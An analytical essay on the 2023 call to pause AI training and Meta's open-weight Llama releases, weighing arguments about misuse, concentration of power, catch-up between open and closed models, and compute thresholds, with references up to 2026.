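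Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the same problem to a US Senate committee a week after Llama 2's release. The Chinese outlet 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026) dates his testimony to 25 July 2023. Faisal's *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (2026) quotes him as saying that once somebody releases a model in an uncontrolled way, "It's entirely out of your hands". Amodei's point is true, although he had a commercial reason to stress it because Anthropic sells access to closed models.

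Advocates of open release reply by citing the two benefits Blumenthal and Hawley had acknowledged: outside scrutiny and less concentrated power. LeCun wrote, in a post collected on Hugging Face, that "openness, transparency, and broad access" make software platforms safer and more secure. Bengio also feared concentrated power, and complained that competition was pushing companies to abandon open science. In April 2023 LeCun said he was not concerned that only a few companies would own the most advanced models. He granted that training the largest models would take a lot of computing power, but he expected simpler but still useful models to become widely available. By June 2026 he was more worried, arguing that democracy would be "in big trouble" without a variety of AI assistants built on an open model.

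The argument about power is the stronger of the two, because it holds even if nobody can repair or recall a released model. But it doesn't show how dangerous a model would have to be before its developer should keep the weights private. According to Faisal, Anthropic says it has never sought a ban on open-weight models and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. It wants mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

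### Nick Clegg and Wendy Hall on Llama 2

Meta's public defence of Llama 2 relied heavily on the argument that the model was weak. The day after the release, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told BBC radio that existential warnings mostly concerned systems that did not yet exist. He said Meta's open models were "far, far, far short of that", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Talk of AI dangers has ‘run ahead of the technology’*, and "quite stupid" in many ways. Taylor (2023), in *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually*, also quotes him comparing them to giant auto-fill tools.

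Clegg was responding in part to Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist and co-chair of the British government's AI review. The Irish Times reported that she had said Meta's model could not be regulated and that releasing it was like "giving people a template to build a nuclear bomb". Clegg called this "complete hyperbole". He said 350 people had stress-tested the models over several months, and that developers were already releasing open models all the time.

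Clegg was right that the comparison was exaggerated, since Llama 2 was roughly as capable as GPT-3.5, which millions of people could already use. But he did not answer Hall's point about regulation, because a model's weakness does not make its copies easier to control. His defence also weakens as models improve. The Irish Times reported that he claimed Llama 2 was safer than any other language model available on the internet, but in the words Taylor quotes, he compared it only with other open-source models. That is a much more modest claim, because it leaves out closed models such as GPT-4.

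### Slowing research withholds knowledge and benefits

LeCun called the pause "a new wave of obscurantism". He compared AI to the printing press, which the Catholic Church resisted and the Ottoman Empire banned. He acknowledged that printing contributed to centuries of religious war, but said it also contributed to the Enlightenment. He thought the Ottoman ban had turned a leading intellectual power into a backwater. Ng said a model better than GPT-4 would help people already using AI in education and healthcare.

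The pause would have withheld less than this suggests, because the letter did not restrict existing models or new uses of them. thezvi expected six months without larger training runs to have very little effect on the pace of progress. Bengio wanted more public money for AI in medicine and climate research, which he thought was less open to misuse than general systems like GPT-4. Ng (2023), in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, argued that a pause would slow valuable innovation and that six months was too short to do much good. These claims are compatible if the benefits are immediate and the dangers decades away, so the second claim depends on human-level AI being distant.

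LeCun has repeated the printing-press argument in disputes about access to AI. In June 2026 he used it against a US decision to block foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models (Kitson, 2026, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*). In November he used it against Amodei, whom he accused of exaggerating the dangers of AI since GPT-2 so that governments would outlaw open models.

The release of GPT-2 gives this accusation some support. OpenAI withheld the full model in February 2019 because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. Researchers at Cornell later rated the credibility of its output out of ten, and 观察者网 reports scores of 6.91 for the full model and 6.72 for a version half its size. The small difference suggests that withholding the last and largest version achieved little, though not that the smaller one was harmless. It also provides little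 evidence about models that can hack other companies.

The comparison with printing fits open release better than it fits the pause. A government that bans presses stops people from sharing knowledge, and keeping weights private has a similar effect. FLI asked labs to delay building more powerful systems, and LeCun's reply holds only if those systems would mainly spread knowledge. In June 2026 he still described language models as a way to spread knowledge rather than generate it, but they have since produced new knowledge in mathematics.

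### Whether anyone could implement a pause

Ng's other main objection was that a pause would not work. He said on Twitter that only governments could realistically implement one, and that having them pause technologies they did not understand would set "a terrible precedent", as Fortune (2023) reported. In his conversation with LeCun, he added that companies and countries were competing too hard to slow down voluntarily.

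Bengio admitted there was only a slim hope of persuading the companies. But he suspected that many people inside them wanted regulation, because the less cautious firms had gained an advantage since ChatGPT. He also thought governments could reach an international agreement on AI, as they had on nuclear weapons. According to thezvi, training was the most promising stage to control because it is slow and expensive and needs a lot of specialised equipment. He accepted that government enforcement could be oppressive, but pointed out that FLI had first asked for a voluntary pause.

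The same disagreement continued in 2026. One expert said in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) that slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties. After the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause in November, the entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, *DealBook AGI panel*, 2026).

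Rival companies have nevertheless become more willing to slow down together than Ng expected. In September 2026 Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk supported it, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Zuckerberg did not, saying that each lab had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely at its own pace, and that Meta had delayed its Muse agent by several months without asking others to do the same. LeCun also rejected a slowdown the following month, telling reporters in Seoul that current AI was not smart enough to control humanity.

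## What open-weight release meant for the letter's effect

The pause letter's effect can be judged by whether labs conformed to it, whether the public and politicians paid more attention to AI risk, or whether AI advanced more slowly than it otherwise would have, and the results can differ. Meta did not depart from the letter's terms by releasing Llama 2, which was well below the GPT-4 threshold, but the release could still have helped other developers move faster.

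### What people concluded after six months

In September 2023, the Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* acknowledged that a pause "never materialized" and that the race between companies had, if anything, intensified. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* said "It Didn't Work". Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* judged that the organisers had failed to secure a pause but might be succeeding in a longer effort to persuade the world to slow AI down.

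Two of the letter's best-known backers had not expected the labs to comply. Musk told a conference in France in June that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and FLI's president, said he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted people to be able to discuss slowing down without fear of being branded "Luddite scaremongers" (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*).

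By that standard the letter did fairly well, although it is hard to separate its influence from that of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which were drawing attention to AI in the same months. The Future of Life Institute pointed to a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and polls showing public concern. All of these came after the letter, but it may not have caused them. The institute offered more direct evidence in its March 2023 FAQs, where it said that UNESCO had used the letter to urge member states to move faster on its AI ethics principles. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection, told Axios that the letter's authors were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Gary Marcus, who had signed, complained that there had been a lot of talk and no new laws.

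There is no sign that AI slowed down. Albergotti asked Tegmark whether the technology had moved faster or slower than he expected over the six months, and Tegmark replied, "About as expected."

Llama 2 hardly featured in these assessments. FLI mentioned neither the model nor Meta in its anniversary statement or newsletter. Axios mentioned Meta only as one of the companies that used the term "frontier AI", and Gizmodo introduced its list of the period's advances by naming Meta and Amazon among the companies investing heavily in the race. The closest FLI's statement came to commenting on open release was Steve Wozniak's warning about the "proliferation of increasingly powerful AI systems". The omission is understandable, since the letter was about training. But FLI had cited the leak of the first LLaMA as a danger in April, and at the anniversary it did not discuss Llama 2, a better model that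 Meta had given away.

### Whether the release shows that Meta ignored the letter

Meta released Llama 2 four months after FLI's letter asked for a pause, but the release is poor evidence that Meta ignored the letter, because a lab that took the letter seriously could also have released the model. LeCun's public rejection of the letter is better evidence that Meta probably did ignore it.

A training run above the GPT-4 threshold between March and September would be much better evidence, though outsiders could not easily have checked for one. Even proof that no such run took place would be weak evidence that the letter had influence. Scott Alexander wrote in *Pause For Thought*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that most people expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare before training their next big models. If they were right, a lab could have complied with the letter without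 changing its schedule.

Alexander was summarising a debate about pausing AI that Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism had hosted in September 2023 on the EA Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI catastrophe. Many participants had signed FLI's letter, yet the organisers could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause. According to Astral Codex Ten, the letter was a compromise between different positions, and people had signed it to show support for one or another of them. The 30,000 signatures are therefore better evidence of concern about AI than of support for the letter's terms.

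### Catching up during a pause

Many critics said a pause would help only those who didn't join it. Mollman quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who was alarmed about AI, as saying "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called it a collective action problem. The Future of Life Institute replied in its FAQs that six months was "not long enough for others to 'catch-up'", and that nobody wins by building a system that may be uncontrollable.

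This objection holds only if a capable rival keeps training while the leaders stop, and if the leaders' head start is short enough for the pause to matter. The letter allowed rivals to train models as powerful as GPT-4 but no more powerful, so a rival could have overtaken OpenAI only by disregarding it. Tegmark told Albergotti that the problem with China was "overhyped", because the Chinese Communist Party had cracked down on its technology companies harder than the United States had and did not want any of them to build something that could overthrow it. FLI's director, Anthony Aguirre, told Axios that China already required approval for products such as chatbots. But requiring approval for products does not necessarily limit training, and a government that fears a private superintelligence may still want one of its own.

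Meta's own progress gives an idea of how long the head start was. Its first model to match GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B, came out on 23 July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4 and ten months after the six-month window closed. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives it 87.3% on MMLU and 89.0% on HumanEval, compared with 85.1% and 86.6% for a version of GPT-4 from January 2024. In the year since Llama 2, Meta had increased the training compute of its largest model about 45 times:

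3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP ÷ 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP ≈ 45

At a steady rate of growth, Meta's compute would have increased by a factor of √45, or about 6.7, in six months, reaching about a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Reaching the full estimate would have taken about ten months. Compute actually grows in jumps, from one big training run to the next, and the GPT-4 estimate is rough. But six months would probably not have been enough even for Meta, one of the richest developers in the world, to match GPT-4's compute, so FLI's answer was a good one in 2023.

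A six-month pause would nevertheless have cut OpenAI's lead over Meta from 16 months to ten, if OpenAI had made no progress while Meta carried on. Astral Codex Ten describes a "surgical pause" in which the leader stops for slightly less time than its rivals need to catch up. In its example, the West can pause for 1.9999 years if China is two years behind. By this rule, OpenAI could have paused for six months in 2023 without losing its lead.

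A pause would be harder for the closed labs now. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones on its overall index of capability, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It had earlier put the lag at three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports longer lags for some skills, including six to seven months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026 and about seven months in a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider two Chinese open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's models so profitable. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), however, expects that open models will not keep up in every area.

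If only the closed labs paused for six months today, they could therefore lose their whole overall lead over open models. The true lead may be somewhat longer, because an index can include only models that outsiders can test. Followers may also slow down without a leader to learn from. But FLI's brief reply to the catch-up objection is no longer enough. Any agreement like the coordinated slowdown that Amodei proposed in September 2026 would have to include the developers of open models, who could otherwise be expected to catch up within months.

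Participants in the EA Forum debate also worried about what would happen when a pause ended. Chips would have kept improving, so labs might make one sudden jump in capability instead of several small steps that they could test along the way. Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, assumed that the computing power available for a given price doubles every 2.5 years, which makes it 16 times as great after ten years. At that rate, it would grow by only about 15% during the six-month pause FLI asked for, so the objection is weak against that pause, though serious against one lasting many years.

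### Capable models below the threshold

A limit on training does not affect models that already exist or fall below the limit. Tegmark recognised part of this problem. When Albergotti asked whether the trend towards smaller models that run on small computers encouraged him, he said it made everything "even more scary", like nuclear weapons miniaturised to fit in a suitcase. He denied that such models were much less powerful, and cited the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, as evidence that they could become very powerful. The brain proves that efficient intelligence is possible, but it doesn't show that anyone was close to building it.

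Meta's next generation of models is better evidence. The table below estimates training compute for the smaller Llama 3.1 models, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, using the rule of six operations per parameter per token. The GPT-4 row uses Epoch AI's compute estimate and the scores OpenAI published in March 2023.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
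| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | 68.9 | 56.8 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 69.4 | 84.5 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 83.6 | 95.1 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 86.4 | 92.0 | 67.0 |

The 70-billion-parameter model used less than a third of GPT-4's estimated compute, yet it came close to the original GPT-4 on general knowledge and beat it at mathematics and programming. The comparison somewhat favors Meta, because the Llama 3.1 scores are for fine-tuned models and the Llama 2 scores are for a base model. Meta also used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller ones, so some of their quality came from a training run above the threshold. Even so, a compute limit fixed at GPT-4's level would have done less and less to restrict what people could do with the models they downloaded. Belrose had predicted that labs under a pause would exploit this by building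 models that had fewer parameters than GPT-4 but used them more efficiently.

Some campaigners shifted their focus from training to release as soon as the letter's six-month window closed. On 29 September 2023, protesters gathered outside Meta's San Francisco office to oppose what they called the "irreversible proliferation" of its models (IEEE Spectrum, *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI*). They demanded that Meta stop publishing weights (insideHPC, *Protestors to Meta AI*, 2023). In *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, the organiser, Elmore (2023), argued that Meta's models could not be safe if anyone could remove the safety measures, and that later models would have more dangerous capabilities.

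The replies to Elmore on the EA Forum show that opposing open release and wanting a pause are separate positions. Matthew Barnett planned to attend the protest although he was "vaguely against trying to stop AI development right now". He did not think the existing Llama models were dangerous, but feared that a single bioterrorist attack using a later model would outweigh all the good that Meta's openness had done. Prometheus, another commenter, thought Meta was the wrong target because it lagged behind three other companies trying to build vastly more capable systems as fast as possible. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, expected the Llama releases so far to be "net positive by a significant margin" and advised Elmore to protest against Meta's policy for future models instead. He worried that people who called current models unsafe would be less credible when they warned about future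 ones. Elmore answered that current models were unsafe too because of what people could use them for.

Ngo and Elmore were disagreeing partly about what economists would call marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define this as the extra risk that open models create beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. They propose that anyone claiming a danger should:

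1. identify the threat and who would carry it out;
2. establish how much of that risk exists already;
3. describe the existing defences;
4. give evidence of what open models add;
5. consider how easily people could defend against the addition;
6. state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. They concluded that the studies had not demonstrated an increased risk, which is different from showing that there was none. In their own preliminary analysis, open models added little to the risk that attackers would find software flaws automatically, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. But open image generators added a lot to the risk of fake sexual images of real people, because users could adapt them to depict a particular person and many of the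 generators ran on a phone or laptop.

This last finding supports the complaint about limits on training, since a pause at GPT-4's level would not have affected an image generator that runs on a phone. It is weak evidence against releasing Llama 2, which produces text. The reassuring finding about software flaws is from early 2024, and Kapoor and colleagues say it depends on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and on the balance between attack and defence not changing much as models improve. If the lag that Epoch AI reports holds, downloadable models would match the hacking skills of the best public closed models of mid-2026 around the end of that year. The framework also leaves out the dangers that most concerned FLI, because Kapoor and colleagues did not consider AI takeover and say the framework cannot account for risks nobody has yet thought of.

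### What other developers gained from Llama

Open release could also have worked against the letter by helping more developers join the race. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta openly hoped that releasing its largest model would "accelerate a responsible path" towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at almost any task. FLI also wanted AI to be developed responsibly, but it opposed speeding up development.

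Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the whole Llama 2 family would have cost about $6 million at February 2024 cloud prices. Free weights are a large saving for a university or a small startup, but not for a big technology company in the United States or China. At the same cost per operation, Llama 3.1 405B would have cost about $140 million to train, so by then Meta was giving away a model that far fewer organisations could have trained themselves.

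Meta's published methods probably helped well-funded rivals more than the Llama 2 weights did. The Llama 3 paper describes how Meta filtered its data and gives the final mixture: about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. Meta made few changes to the network's design and attributes most of the improvement to better data and more compute, so a rival that copied its methods would still need enough chips to train the model.

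Meta also used Llama 2 directly in building Llama 3. Its researchers gave Llama 2's chat model a description of the quality they wanted, used it to label whether web pages met that standard, and trained a smaller, faster program on those labels to filter text for Llama 3. A model far below the GPT-4 threshold therefore helped produce one that reached it. Other developers could have used Llama 2 in the same way if they were willing to break its licence.

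It is harder to say how much Meta's release helped Chinese developers. The Chinese developer Z.ai made the open model that Epoch AI ranks highest for cyber capabilities, which shows that Chinese developers are now very good at building open models. It doesn't show that they needed Llama to get there, since they could have learned from other published research or worked things out for themselves. American companies can also now build on Chinese models as easily as Chinese companies could once build on Llama.

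### Openness, power and safety research

Other people thought the spread of capable models was good. In the EA Forum debate, Quintin Pope argued that the greatest danger from AI was that it would concentrate power in dictators or corporations. According to Astral Codex Ten, he would support regulation that helped small labs catch up with big ones, and oppose regulation that concentrated AI in a few "supposedly-safer" companies. Pope thus welcomed the catching up that critics of the pause feared, and could accept everything in the calculation about Meta's progress and still consider a smaller lead for OpenAI an improvement.

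Kapoor and colleagues agree that open weights spread power in some ways. A company that keeps its model closed decides what the model may do for everyone. People who have the weights can set different rules, and can process medical or financial data without sending it to the developer. But they doubt that open models will reduce concentration among the companies that supply chips and computing power. Anyone who wants to train a rival to the largest models still has to buy from those suppliers.

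Belrose's argument about safety research is more directly relevant to a pause. She thought a pause would harm this research by restricting it to models no stronger than GPT-4. She pointed out that before GPT-3 in 2020, safety researchers had no general-purpose system to experiment on, and she considered most of their theory from those years useless or misleading. She was hopeful about modern AI because a neural network, unlike a brain, is a "white box" in which researchers can read and change every connection.

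Researchers can examine a model's internals only if they have its weights, which those outside OpenAI had for Llama 2 but not for GPT-4. Kapoor and colleagues say that several kinds of research on safety, security and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) require weights. Open weights also let scientists repeat an experiment after a company has retired the model it used. Outside researchers could therefore have studied Llama 2 during what remained of the proposed pause. Mostaque's support for both a pause at the frontier and open models below it makes good sense on these grounds.

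Studying Llama 2 will reveal little about the worst dangers if they appear only in models stronger than GPT-4, as Belrose's objection to a pause suggests. Open weights also let people remove a model's safeguards, although Kapoor and colleagues point out that people can weaken those of closed models too when the developer offers fine-tuning as a service.

Governments took up the question of open weights soon after the window closed, but not always in the way the protesters wanted. Kapoor and colleagues recount that a US executive order commissioned a report on both the benefits and the risks of open models, and that EU negotiators partly exempted these models from the AI Act's obligations. FLI had wanted politicians to pay more attention to AI, but some who did concluded that open models deserved lighter rules.

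Meta later became less committed to openness. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (August 2025), Brooks criticised both Meta and OpenAI for moving towards proprietary models, and warned of a "digital feudalism" in which people could not inspect or control the services they relied on. Open models kept improving anyway, with Chinese developers among the leaders. If the protesters had persuaded Meta to stop releasing model weights in 2023, they might have delayed the spread of capable models, but other developers could still have released their own.
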